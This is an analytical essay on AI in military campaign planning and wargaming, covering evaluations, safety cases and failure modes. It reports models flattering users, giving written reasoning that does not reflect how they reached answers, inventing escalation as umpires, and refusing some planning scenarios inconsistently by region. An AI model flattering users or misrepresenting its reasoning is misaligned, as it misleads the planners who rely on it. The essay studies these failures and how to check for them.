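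His critique is really of bad measures, which people have always been able to produce without AI. McNamara's staff did, and any staff that scores its options against weighted criteria may do so again. People also wrote COA-GPT's scoring table and could rewrite it, and Gallitelli himself proposes a successor that would attach risk ranges and confidence estimates to each option. AI makes the problem worse mainly by producing more options. A planner comparing three will probably notice an absurd score, but one who receives dozens within seconds, which Gallitelli counts among the system's advantages, has to sort them by score.

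Compton and colleagues describe how wargame umpires can use simulation results without being bound by them. Before a game, analysts simulate the engagements that are likely to occur, such as a submarine meeting a minefield, and give the umpires a table of probable results. The umpires still make the rulings, and the players can dispute them. Compton and colleagues warn that people often accept a ruling without question when a model makes it.

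### The working rules

Wilcox and Metcalf distrust checklists because the technology changes too fast, so they offer principles instead. One is that planners should think before they prompt. The corps staff would do its own mission analysis, sketch its northern and southern options, and only then ask the system what the staff had overlooked.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this order of work with sixty people who had to find arguments for a short text on health. Half could use a language model from the start, while the others first had to write three ideas of their own. Those who began alone felt more strongly that the result was their own (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), and their ideas overlapped less with the model's. They also produced more ideas on average, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A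 short delay may not be enough in military planning, however. In a wargame on 18 July 2025, a team that had been discouraged from using the AI tool Donovan at the outset still anchored on its flawed first recommendation.

In training, officers should also push the model until it fails, so that they see its limits before they rely on it. They could, for example, ask it for a movement table and check the table by hand. This training has to be repeated with every new model. An officer who learned in 2025 that a model couldn't add will look for mistakes in the wrong place once its successor adds correctly but makes other errors.

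The last principle is that the people who will brief the plan must take ownership of it. If the tool starts to weaken their understanding of the plan, they should work without it until they understand the plan again. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because planners who no longer understand a plan are unlikely to notice. A chief of staff could check by having them close their laptops and asking what the corps would do if the bridges were gone.

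Hochfellner would build such habits earlier, by having military schools teach AI as part of operational planning, in simulation-supported exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. The pauses are meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. But students can use a pause only if they can judge a plan unaided, which is a reason to have them plan by hand before adding AI to the exercise.

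### Does anyone listen to the second voice?

A staff that consults the AI last may miss a good idea it would never have had itself, because by then it already has a plan and may dismiss the AI's suggestion.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin lesions and faked videos. When people had already made up their minds and the AI disagreed, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In 100 typical judgements, that meant missing about fourteen good corrections and accepting about three bad ones. A campaign plan can't be checked against a known right answer, and an AI that drafts one may well be wrong more often than these systems were. Even so, a staff that consults the AI only after making up its mind is likely to miss some good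 corrections.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decide whenever they disagree. This method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten of their datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But the second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, and rejected wrong AI answers less than half the time.

A headquarters could copy the arrangement by having the staff and the machine draft options separately and giving both sets to an officer who had worked on neither. A reply to a listener under War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), apparently written by Wilcox or Metcalf, describes a similar exercise at the War College, in which a foreign officer ran a team of AI agents alongside a human planning team. The two teams produced broadly similar results, with different emphases and very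 different levels of detail. If that result is typical, a staff loses little by thinking before it consults the machine.

The staff could also use the AI early to ask questions rather than propose options. In two experiments described in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed better ideas when a language model asked them questions, but not when it offered suggestions. An adviser that opened mission analysis by asking why the junction mattered might change the staff's thinking without giving them a draft to get attached to. Ideas also improved when the model led the whole process, which is harder to reconcile with Wilcox and Metcalf's advice.

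Wilcox himself has warned against excessive caution. He and Pfaff recall that armies first assigned tanks to the infantry, where the tanks advanced at walking pace. They expect AI to remain underused if it only speeds up existing procedures. A rule that the staff must always think before consulting AI could be a similar mistake.

### When the tool writes the whole option

Gallitelli says doctrine should describe AI as a tool for generating, refining and testing courses of action, but in the same article he wants AI agents to be "effective active members" of the planning team. It is easy to slip from the first description to the second because a tool that generates whole options already does much of a team member's work.

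When the staff asks an AI for three ways to seize the junction, a complete course of action will include choices the staff didn't ask about, such as which division leads, how long the feint lasts and which losses are tolerable. If the staff starts planning from that draft, the AI has framed the plan, even though the request looked like tool use. The same draft is a useful comparison once the staff has developed its own options.

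AI can therefore remain a tool rather than a partner, but only if the staff thinks first, and no supplier can build that order of work into the software. A commander could enforce it by requiring planners to record their own options before they read the AI's. This adds little delay when there are weeks to plan, but a staff with two hours will be tempted to skip the step and edit whatever the AI has written. It would do better to ask the AI for specific pieces of work, such as a march table or a list of objections to the northern crossing, and put the plan together itself.

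## The case for keeping AI out of real plans until it is shown to be safe

Wilcox and Metcalf rely on officers who have thought a problem through to catch the AI's mistakes. Some researchers think this safeguard is too weak, at least when the AI plays the enemy or decides what happens in a wargame. In "Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts", Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system is safe for a stated use.

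Matlin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, surveyed 100 studies with Mahajan and colleagues in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025). They wrote that AI systems are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They think this makes safety research more urgent, because such systems can sway large decisions.

The demand applies to open-ended wargames, in which players may attempt any move they can describe and the umpire may also answer in words. If the corps staff uses a table of results to decide what happens to its bridges, a language model in the red cell can try any move but cannot declare that it worked. When language models serve as both red cell and umpire, they write the enemy's moves and decide the results. Matlin's rule does not cover looking up a bridge's load limit or checking a fuel calculation, because neither is a wargame.

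### Five ways an AI wargame can fail

Matlin names five failure modes. The names are terse, but the example of the corps that has to seize a rail junction can show what they mean.

**Decision laundering** means passing off somebody's choice as the result of analysis. Suppose the chief of staff prefers the northern route. He keeps rewording the simulated enemy's instructions and rerunning the game until that route wins, then tells the commander that the wargame supports it. Matlin and colleagues warn in their survey that a change in instructions can alter a model's behaviour enough for users to get the outcome they want. Models' answers also tend to flatter users, which may confirm what the staff already believed.

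AI advisers can obscure who is responsible for a decision even when everyone acts in good faith. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". If the software drops a southern route before the commander sees the list of options, and nobody notices, his signature makes that omission a command decision, and it becomes hard to say later who is responsible for it.

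**Adjudication opacity** means that nobody can establish why the umpire ruled as it did. Suppose an AI umpire rules that two of the corps's three bridges survive the shelling. If the ruling came from a table, a sceptical engineer could find the relevant row and dispute the number. He can get a fluent explanation from the model, but Matlin and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. Human umpires rationalise too, but players can at least argue with them and learn their prejudices over the years.

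**Role collapse** happens when a model stops playing its part. Developers train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which prepares them poorly to play an enemy general. If the staff ask the simulated general about his reserve under a flag of truce, he might simply tell them where it is. A model that plays several parts can also mix up what each one knows. If one model plays the general, his superior and the umpire, the general may respond to the feint in the south as though he knew it was a feint. The staff would then wrongly conclude that deception is useless against this enemy.

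**Escalation through adjudication** means that the umpire's rulings raise the level of violence, whatever the players intended. Suppose the corps shells a fuel depot near the junction, and the AI umpire adds that the strike killed a visiting minister and that the enemy is readying its missiles. Neither side chose this, but both must now respond to it, and after three more rounds the northern option looks reckless. The staff may then discard a sound plan because of details the umpire invented. Experiments have found that models playing states often escalate, but more restrained players would not stop the umpire from adding escalation of its own.

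In a **failure of strategic imagination**, the simulated enemy makes only familiar moves. Over a thousand runs, he might send his reserve north, send it south or hold it back, but never blow up the junction himself or offer a ceasefire as the first bridge goes down. The number of runs makes the search look thorough even though every run leaves out the same possibilities.

Some of these failures have fairly simple remedies. A human umpire with tables of results removes most of the opacity and most of the escalation caused by rulings. Using a separate model for each role, with only the information that role should have, makes it harder for the enemy general to see through the feint by accident. A complete log of every run, including the ones the chief of staff threw away, would expose much of the laundering. Matlin's rule looks broader than some of the hazards require, since a game in which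 a model suggests moves to a human red cell avoids several of them. A lack of imagination is harder to fix because the staff can't list the moves they haven't thought of. Human red cells also overlook moves, though probably not all the same ones.

### What a safety case would contain

Safety cases are familiar from industries such as nuclear power, where operators have to make the argument for safety before they may run a plant. For the corps's AI adviser, the main parts might look like this:

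| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staffs that use the system in their red cell adopt seriously flawed plans no more often than staffs with a purely human red cell. |
| Intended use | The system suggests enemy moves in wargames on contingency plans. A human red cell chooses among them, and a human umpire rules on the results. |
| Hazards | The five failure modes, leaks of classified plans, and loss of the network in the middle of planning. |
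| Evidence | Trials with errors planted in the plans, repeated games with reworded instructions, blind ratings by experts on the enemy, and complete logs. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The supplier changes the model, the simulated enemy acts on information it should not have, or the staff can no longer obtain the logs. |

It is hard to get evidence that an AI adviser is safe. Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety for this use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and there is no answer key for what an enemy general will do with his reserve. The 2025 survey found no standard way to measure how models perform over long tasks that involve people. Using other language models as judges introduces its own errors, so the remaining option is expensive trials with human experts.

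Some existing work could contribute to a safety case. Wolfe concluded from the game with NATO attachés that a credible AI adversary needs transparent decision logic and clearly represented objectives. An auditor could test this by recording the enemy's aims before play and checking each move against them. In its Rasputitsa experiment, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre separately assessed language models at ruling on moves, helping players, running a side on their own and writing scenarios. Separate assessments are useful because a safety case has to cover a particular use, and a model that writes good scenarios may rule badly on moves. But a model's competence in a game is not yet evidence about the quality of the plans that the game produces.

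Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the AI. The corps would play its game to learn when the model gives away its reserve or invents a dead minister, and would use other means to decide where to cross the river. Such games can expose failures, but a game that goes smoothly does not show that the system is safe.

Conditions for withdrawal matter because models change quickly, and evidence about the version a staff tested in March may not apply to the one its supplier installs in June. Indo-Pacific Command wants to be able to swap one model for another, but each swap would require revisiting the safety case. A command could prepare safety cases for two or three models in advance, but this would cost two or three times as much.

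### Machines playing machines

A good safety case would not answer the objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). Panda, who studies nuclear escalation, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, were responding to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which language models played both sides of simulated nuclear crises. They regard a wargame as a way of studying human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits and appetites for risk that might never come up in an interview. How and why they reach a decision matters as much as the decision itself, so the debrief is essential. Panda and Reddie argue that it is a category error to treat such a game as a search for the best move, and that games between language models produce data about language models rather than about human judgement.

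No improvement in the models would meet this objection, whereas better evidence could in principle satisfy Matlin. But the objection applies only in part to planning wargames. A corps staff plays through its northern option to find out that it is short of bridging equipment, not to study its own psychology, and it can discover the shortage no matter who or what plays the enemy. But whether the enemy general will commit his reserve at the first report of bridging depends on his judgement, and a thousand games between models would show only how often models commit the reserve.

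Panda and Reddie accept many uses of AI to support games played by people. They would let language models write scenarios, prepare answers to players' requests for information, help a red cell think through the enemy's responses, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of debrief notes. They would also let a model advise umpires on whether an unusual move is plausible. Matlin has more reason to worry about that last use, because such advice could discourage the move the staff most needs to see.

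*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis supported a finding from AI-only games that nuclear use is most plausible when a threat is critical but not existential. If human and machine games agree, we may learn something about people from machine games after all. Panda and Reddie could answer that the models were trained on much the same strategic literature that the people who design and play such exercises have read, so we should expect some agreement.

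Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play matrix games as experts do. In these games, players argue in words for the effects of their moves. People hold grudges against the facilitator, favour some of the other players, and play with survival in mind. They also forget things, and Cohen points out that it is unclear what they forget and how much, so it is hard to see how anyone would build this into a model. A system that can recall every clause of a treaty may therefore poorly represent a minister who only partly remembers it.

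Progress in AI does not refute this objection, which concerns how closely AI resembles human players, not how well it plays. More skilled AI might even resemble them less. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports that when the US military earlier tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

However, Cohen's argument is less damaging to AI red cells than it first appears. The grudges an American major brings to the role of an enemy general are no guide to that general's quarrel with his own superior. Human players remind a staff that people do strange things, but they can't tell it which ones this enemy will do.

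### Keeping AI out altogether

A stricter rule would bar all AI advice from decisions to start a war or use nuclear weapons. Governments have not gone that far. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, describe a broad consensus that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that consensus, a president could still base the decision on an AI assessment that nobody in the room can audit. Erskine and Miller also find that states have barely begun to discuss limits on AI advice about going to war more generally.

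Much of the argument for exclusion comes from writers who do not call for it themselves. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, starts from the principle that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Before an AI can estimate that prospect, someone has to define success. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In 2011 an AI would surely have forecast NATO's quick victory in Libya, but that forecast would not have covered the political collapse that followed.

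Renic worries most about the leaders who receive such forecasts. He thinks they will come to treat war as an engineering problem and lose what he calls a "tragic sensibility", an awareness of how little anyone can foresee. Yet his recommendations are comparatively mild. He wants governments to preserve time for deliberation and to find the points at which people can no longer exercise real control. If he is right that the forecasts themselves crowd out judgement, that seems a better argument for banning them than for testing them.

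Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects on engineering grounds. She doubts that generative AI can handle novel situations in war, and considers false outputs inherent in how the models work. She also calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because often the only difference is the presence of a human prone to automation bias. Her doubt about novel situations will carry less weight as models improve, but better models won't make the human more vigilant and may make them less so.

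Others expect AI advice to help. Erskine and Miller cite the philosopher Karina Vold, who suggests that such advice could strengthen commanders' reasoning by narrowing the options and offsetting fatigue and emotion. Renic himself calls the human record of judging wars in advance "dismal", and lists revenge, fear and frustration among the reasons states have fought reckless wars. A ban would remove one possible check on those motives.

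For nuclear weapons, requiring a safety case would have nearly the same effect as a ban. Panda and Reddie note that there has never been a nuclear war between states to observe. A safety case for AI advice on nuclear use would therefore have no real examples to draw on, and an honest auditor would probably have to reject it.

A ban would also be hard to limit to cabinet deliberations, because leaders weigh a war partly by reading the contingency plans for it. If an AI-run wargame produced the estimate that the junction will fall in three days, AI has advised on the war even if nobody consults it when the decision is made. Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to use their own systems, so a leader might receive several AI-based assessments at once, and these might conflict. A government that wanted such a ban would at least have to require its planning staffs to mark every estimate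 that came from an AI.

### Human plans have never met this standard

Nobody asks a human staff for a safety case. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that human players bring biases to wargames that are hard to control for, including a bias towards action, and that running enough human games to test for them would cost too much. CSIS calls existing wargames costly and opaque. Expert judgement outside games is no more reassuring. Renic recalls that in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A headquarters that rejects an AI wargame because it has no safety case will probably use a human game that has none either, or run no game at all.

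Matlin could accept all of this and still keep the rule, provided the safety case makes a comparative claim like the one in the table. The poor human record would then make the standard easier to meet. There are also reasons to require more documentation for AI than for human planners. Renic notes that AI advice may in some cases be as unreliable as human advice but harder to diagnose and correct. A model installed in every headquarters may also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas different human staffs make different mistakes.

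Delay also has drawbacks. While auditors work, contingency plans are tested against whichever officers are free to play the enemy, and a rival may adopt AI without waiting for an audit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), however, argues that lower safety thresholds may themselves put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because unreliable systems cause mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. That warning is plausible, but like most claims about the drawbacks of waiting, it is not based on measurement.

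The harm from waiting depends heavily on the setting. A staff with months to write a contingency plan loses little by waiting some weeks for an audit. Waiting does far more harm in a live operation, but nobody can assemble a safety case in two hours, so a force would have to do that work in peacetime or plan without AI. The rule would have little effect on simulated enemies at present. Cohen knows of very few professional wargames that have used language models as independent players outside experiments.

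A more awkward problem is that the demand might be impossible to meet, which would keep AI out of real plans permanently. If benchmarks don't count, wargames can only reveal failures, and no real plan may draw on the system, it is unclear where evidence of safety would come from.

A shadow trial could get round this. The staff would plan as usual while the AI wargame ran separately on the same plan, with its results sealed until the commander had decided. Reviewers would then count the real flaws that only the AI had found, the flaws it had missed and its false alarms. The trial would produce evidence from real plans without influencing the commander's decisions. But the sealed results might contain a vital warning, so headquarters would have to start with plans that nobody expects to need soon, and reopen them if the results revealed a serious problem.

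## Are the options AI proposes better than a staff's own?

Several teams have compared machine plans with human ones, though they used exercises, laboratories and a computer game rather than real contingency plans. Where they timed both, the machines were much faster. Whether the machines' options were better is less clear, because the comparisons measured different things. A common measure is viability, the share of proposed options that judges rate as workable with the forces, time and rules given. This is a low standard, since the northern and southern routes to the rail junction may both be viable and the corps commander still has to find out which will lead to fewer deaths.

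### How a language model drafts an option

COA-GPT, whose scoring Gallitelli criticised, is the easiest system to follow from start to finish. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe using GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from late 2023, to plan a river crossing.

The researchers begin with standing instructions, in which they tell the model that it assists a military commander and may give a unit one of two orders: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must get an order. The instructions also include a few lines of doctrine that name forms of manoeuvre, such as the envelopment and the frontal attack. The researchers ask the model to explain why each option is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which is close to the tests a human staff applies. But the model writes these justifications itself, and its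 claim that an option is feasible does not prove, for example, that the tanks can reach the bridge in time.

In the experiment, a force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The model received this mission as text, together with the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides. A real corps staff would not know the position of every enemy unit.

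Within seconds the model returned several options, each with a name, a short description and a full set of orders. The software drew the orders on a map as arrows. A user could pick an option and have the model revise it by asking for changes in ordinary language. Once the user approved the result, the system repeatedly played it out and scored it in a modified version of StarCraft II, a computer strategy game.

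To keep the comparison consistent, Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the same two instructions as feedback on every option. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges, split the other ground forces into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery. Scores rose with feedback, but the second instruction is already most of a plan, so the improvement mainly shows that the model could carry out a human's idea.

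Even without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario. The best version, which used feedback, scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

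The contest disadvantaged COA-GPT in one way and favoured it in another. The human moved units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and could not react to later events, which probably explains some of the losses. But the enemy was easy to plan against, because its ground units held fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The game left out a corps commander's main uncertainty, which is where the enemy will send its reserve.

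### Checking the draft before anyone sees it

A language model can write orders that its units cannot carry out, and COA-GPT had no separate step to catch this before the simulation. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, added one. The task is an air attack in which bombers must destroy a defended target while fighters keep the air defences busy. One AI agent proposes routes, and a second estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time. A third turns this into a timetable of actions for each aircraft. A program with fixed rules then checks the plan for violations, such as actions that clash or use more ammunition than the aircraft carry, and sends it back for repair with a list of what is wrong.

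For the corps, such a program could reject a plan that needs the same bridging unit at two crossings on one morning, but nobody has a rule it could use to reject a plan with an unconvincing feint.

The repaired plan goes into a simulator, where an AI opponent predicts the aircraft's paths and shifts its defences to meet them. Plans from the full system succeeded 61% of the time, against 49% for plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models that planned alone. This supports dividing up the work and checking it, but the comparison was only between AI planners, so it doesn't show whether officers would have done better or worse than either.

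Huang and colleagues also varied the opponent. In the easier scenario, plans by the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67% of the time when another language model directed the defences, but only 4% of the time against IFPV's own opponent. The difference is not explained by how sophisticated the opponent was, because the plans succeeded only 7% of the time against the simplest one, which the paper labels "No_Brain". The averages for the language-model opponent are all exact thirds, which suggests as few as three runs, so the 67% may be partly luck. A success rate for an AI's options therefore means little unless it is reported with the opponent used and the number of runs.

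### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known contests between people and machines are a series of short experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since mid-2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a military team build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force claimed a seven-fold gain in speed in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

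In the DASH-2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, crews chose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Developers watched crews do this unaided and then had two weeks to build and adjust their tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Somebody would have to check these for bad solutions.

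Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the AI options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gave the example of plans that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

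The official statement and the general can both be right, because people also propose options that would not work. But a program that ignores cloud will ignore it in all 300 options, whereas three officers probably won't all forget the weather. One correction to the program then fixes every option. In one case in DASH-2, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

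DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and came closer to planning, since participants had to produce whole courses of action. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), 97% of the best machine's options were viable, compared with 48% of people's. The AI systems could generate options in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

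Forty-eight per cent is a poor score for professionals, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, explained much of it in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under stress the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

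The winning machine's developers had also standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. A human crew might have done better too if someone had spent days preparing its briefing.

More importantly, the headline compares the best AI tool with typical human crews. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the scores of the other AI tools or of the best human crew. If the average tool scored 60% and the best crew 80%, the same experiment would support a very different headline. Neither account states whether the judges knew which options came from a machine.

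Weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH-2, played only a small part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Coping with an announced closure is not evidence that the software would check the forecast and choose a different weapon. Ohlund's team reported seeing no hallucinations, meaning facts invented by the model. But none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that units can execute.

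*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another DASH, a two-week event that ended in 2026. The Department of the Air Force announced it on 8 September. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and a government-owned program let tools from competing companies run in one test environment. The officials in the article discuss workload, teamwork and faster procurement but give no figures for speed or viability, so the event does nothing to settle the doubts about DASH-3. The Air Force could help settle them by using the common test environment to run every tool on the same problems and publishing the full range of scores.

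DASH is good evidence that software can turn a clear, limited problem into workable options faster than people working under stress and outside their field. This is useful to campaign planners because a campaign plan contains hundreds of such problems. But each DASH problem comes with its aim, forces and weapon performance already specified. The corps staff has to work out whether it should seize the junction at all, and it has weeks rather than an hour, so the software's speed is less of an advantage.

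### Evidence closer to a campaign

Scale AI's 36% figure comes from mission analysis, which is the right kind of work to test. *Media Monitor*, which relays the claim from Breaking Defense, adds that the faster teams' output was as good as or better than that of control groups. The War College trials of 2024 had no control groups. But *Media Monitor* identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization", and it mentions the test alongside Thunderforge without stating that the teams used it. Neither that summary nor Scale AI's advertisement reports how many teams took part, how experienced they were or who rated their work.

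The 36% figure is believable but modest. If mission analysis takes a third of the planning time, finishing it 36% faster shortens planning by about 12%. Faster mission analysis is also no evidence about Thunderforge's draft plans or automated wargames, which make up most of what the buyers were promised.

An experiment at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth found a bigger saving. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a staff of 14 students who did mission analysis by the usual methods in about five hours. Two other students built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform, and finished in two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The work took about 70 person-hours for the staff of 14 and four for the pair using AI.

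The AI team's problem statement and mission statement were clearer and shorter than the staff's. Weist and Kepley rate its whole briefing as 60% equivalent to the staff's, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The lack of drawings is a temporary problem that newer software may already have fixed. The briefing also left out risk assessments, which is more worrying. Weist and Kepley attribute this to gaps in the agents' instructions, which means two people forgot to ask for something that one of the other 14 would probably have raised.

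Equivalence is also an odd measure of which plan is better. The human briefing counts as perfect, so an AI briefing that improved on it would lose marks for being different. This was one trial with students, and the article does not mention independent judges.

Cyber defence has produced a more detailed comparison. In Locked Shields, a NATO exercise, national teams defend the military networks and critical infrastructure of a fictional country. In 2025, all 17 teams received the same scenario and orders. Sarjakivi and Moilanen, in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, gave that material to AI agents and compared the results with what the teams had done. Sarjakivi had led the Finnish team that won the exercise in 2022. Three experts who had led their own countries' teams judged the AI plans. The best type of agent scored 7 out of 10, and 80% on whether a team could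 execute the plan.

That agent, which ran on GPT-5 and had the relevant documents placed directly in its instructions, got full marks from the experts for choosing what to defend first. The others invented some of the systems they were supposed to defend or gave incomplete lists. All the agents struggled with staffing, proposing teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Some reduction may be justified, because the most successful human teams were 23% smaller than average, but the agents' reductions were much larger.

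Sarjakivi and Moilanen passed their best plan to another agent that used a separate wargaming tool to improve it, but the plan got worse. The agent concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of what the team had to defend. This result complicates the lesson from IFPV, whose rule checker only reports violations. A tool that prompts a rewrite of the whole plan can damage parts that were already sound, so a staff would have to compare the new version with the old one line by line.

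The study does not show whether the machines or the human teams planned better. The experts scored only the machines' plans. The human plans were not available, so Sarjakivi and Moilanen reconstructed the teams' main decisions from reports written after the exercise. They also ran each agent three times and kept the best answer. Quality varied a great deal between runs, so a staff that asked only once might get one of the worse answers.

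The British defence ministry's Machine Speed Command and Control project is the only one of these to test AI on the design of a joint campaign. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues report two trials from early 2024 in which a pair of former operational-level planners worked on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. One AI agent mapped the parties with an interest in an issue and described how each saw it. The other proposed decisive conditions, the intermediate changes a campaign must bring about, such as control of the air over the landing beaches.

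The first agent found parties that the planners had not considered or had not known about, and its map prompted a long discussion of how each might react. The planners thought some of the second agent's proposals were new and useful. Others belonged to the level of a single battle, or were reasoned backwards from the desired result without identifying what would make it possible. The planners had to spend extra time working out where the weaker proposals had come from. They trusted the first agent more, and the researchers suggest this may be because it did an analyst's job rather than the planners' own.

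The trials cannot support Turner and colleagues' conclusion that people and AI together did better than either would have alone. The two planners belonged to the research team, had already planned the invasion of Sicily for an earlier part of the project, and worked without time pressure. Team members also stood in for unfinished parts of the software. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call for tests with new scenarios and people who have not seen them before. Another drawback of using Sicily is that a language model's training data probably included the outcome of the invasion.

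They also argue, more interestingly, that accuracy is the wrong measure for operational planning. They reason that complex problems have no correct formulation, so planners should ask whether the AI's output is plausible and stimulates their thinking. This seems right for a list of interested parties, where one good addition justifies several useless ones, but the load limit of a bridge has to be accurate. Most courses of action contain both ideas and facts. A plan for a river crossing can stimulate planners' thinking and still drown people if the pontoons it relies on are in another country. Staffs would do well to separate an option's ideas from its facts, and judge only the ideas by whether they are useful.

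### Would the options be lawful?

An option that would work may still be illegal. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recommend lawful options by giving nine of them 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Many contained a legal difficulty, such as a military target beside a hospital or an attack likely to kill civilians out of proportion to its military value. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a lawful recommendation at 92% of the points where the law limited its options. The weakest, a small model that can run on a laptop, did so at 31%.

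If 92 per cent of decisions are lawful, a plan with a hundred such decisions would contain eight unlawful ones. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, followed by attacks on protected sites. The models more often missed a legal limit than violated one they had identified, and the latter was rare. This is encouraging for planners, because a legal adviser can list protected sites and limits before the model starts drafting. Models also did better when they reasoned step by step before answering.

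Refusals are a poor guide to how careful a model is. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8%, yet Claude complied with the law more often when it answered. Every commercial model refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the models refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A headquarters might therefore find that its adviser refuses to help with a contingency plan for one region but writes one for another.

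Planning quality fell as the scenarios became more complex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country but 0.80 in cities, and 0.95 when the two sides were evenly matched but 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong. Small models did far worse throughout, and compressing them to save memory lowered their legal compliance further, in one case from 31% to 7.5%. If the enemy cuts a headquarters' network, relying on a small local model could therefore be worse than having no AI adviser.

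The scores are open to question because three of the nine models tested also did the marking, using criteria written by three military lawyers. Each scenario covers a single engagement rather than a campaign. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better. No officers took the same test, so nobody knows whether a human staff would reach 92%.

### The question nobody raised

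All these tests score the options a system proposes, and they are much worse at detecting what it leaves out. In the class exercise on 1 July 2025 that made Wilcox more cautious, neither the language model nor the students raised Taiwan, the most widely discussed cause of a possible war between the United States and China. Every option proposed might still have been viable, lawful and well written, and a DASH judge could have given the set full marks.

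The students also missed Taiwan, so the model did no worse than they did. But the strongest argument for an AI partner is that it will suggest what the staff has overlooked, and here it did not. This might plausibly recur, because a model's answer depends on how its users describe the problem, and a description that leaves out Taiwan makes an answer without Taiwan more likely. One exercise cannot show how often this happens.

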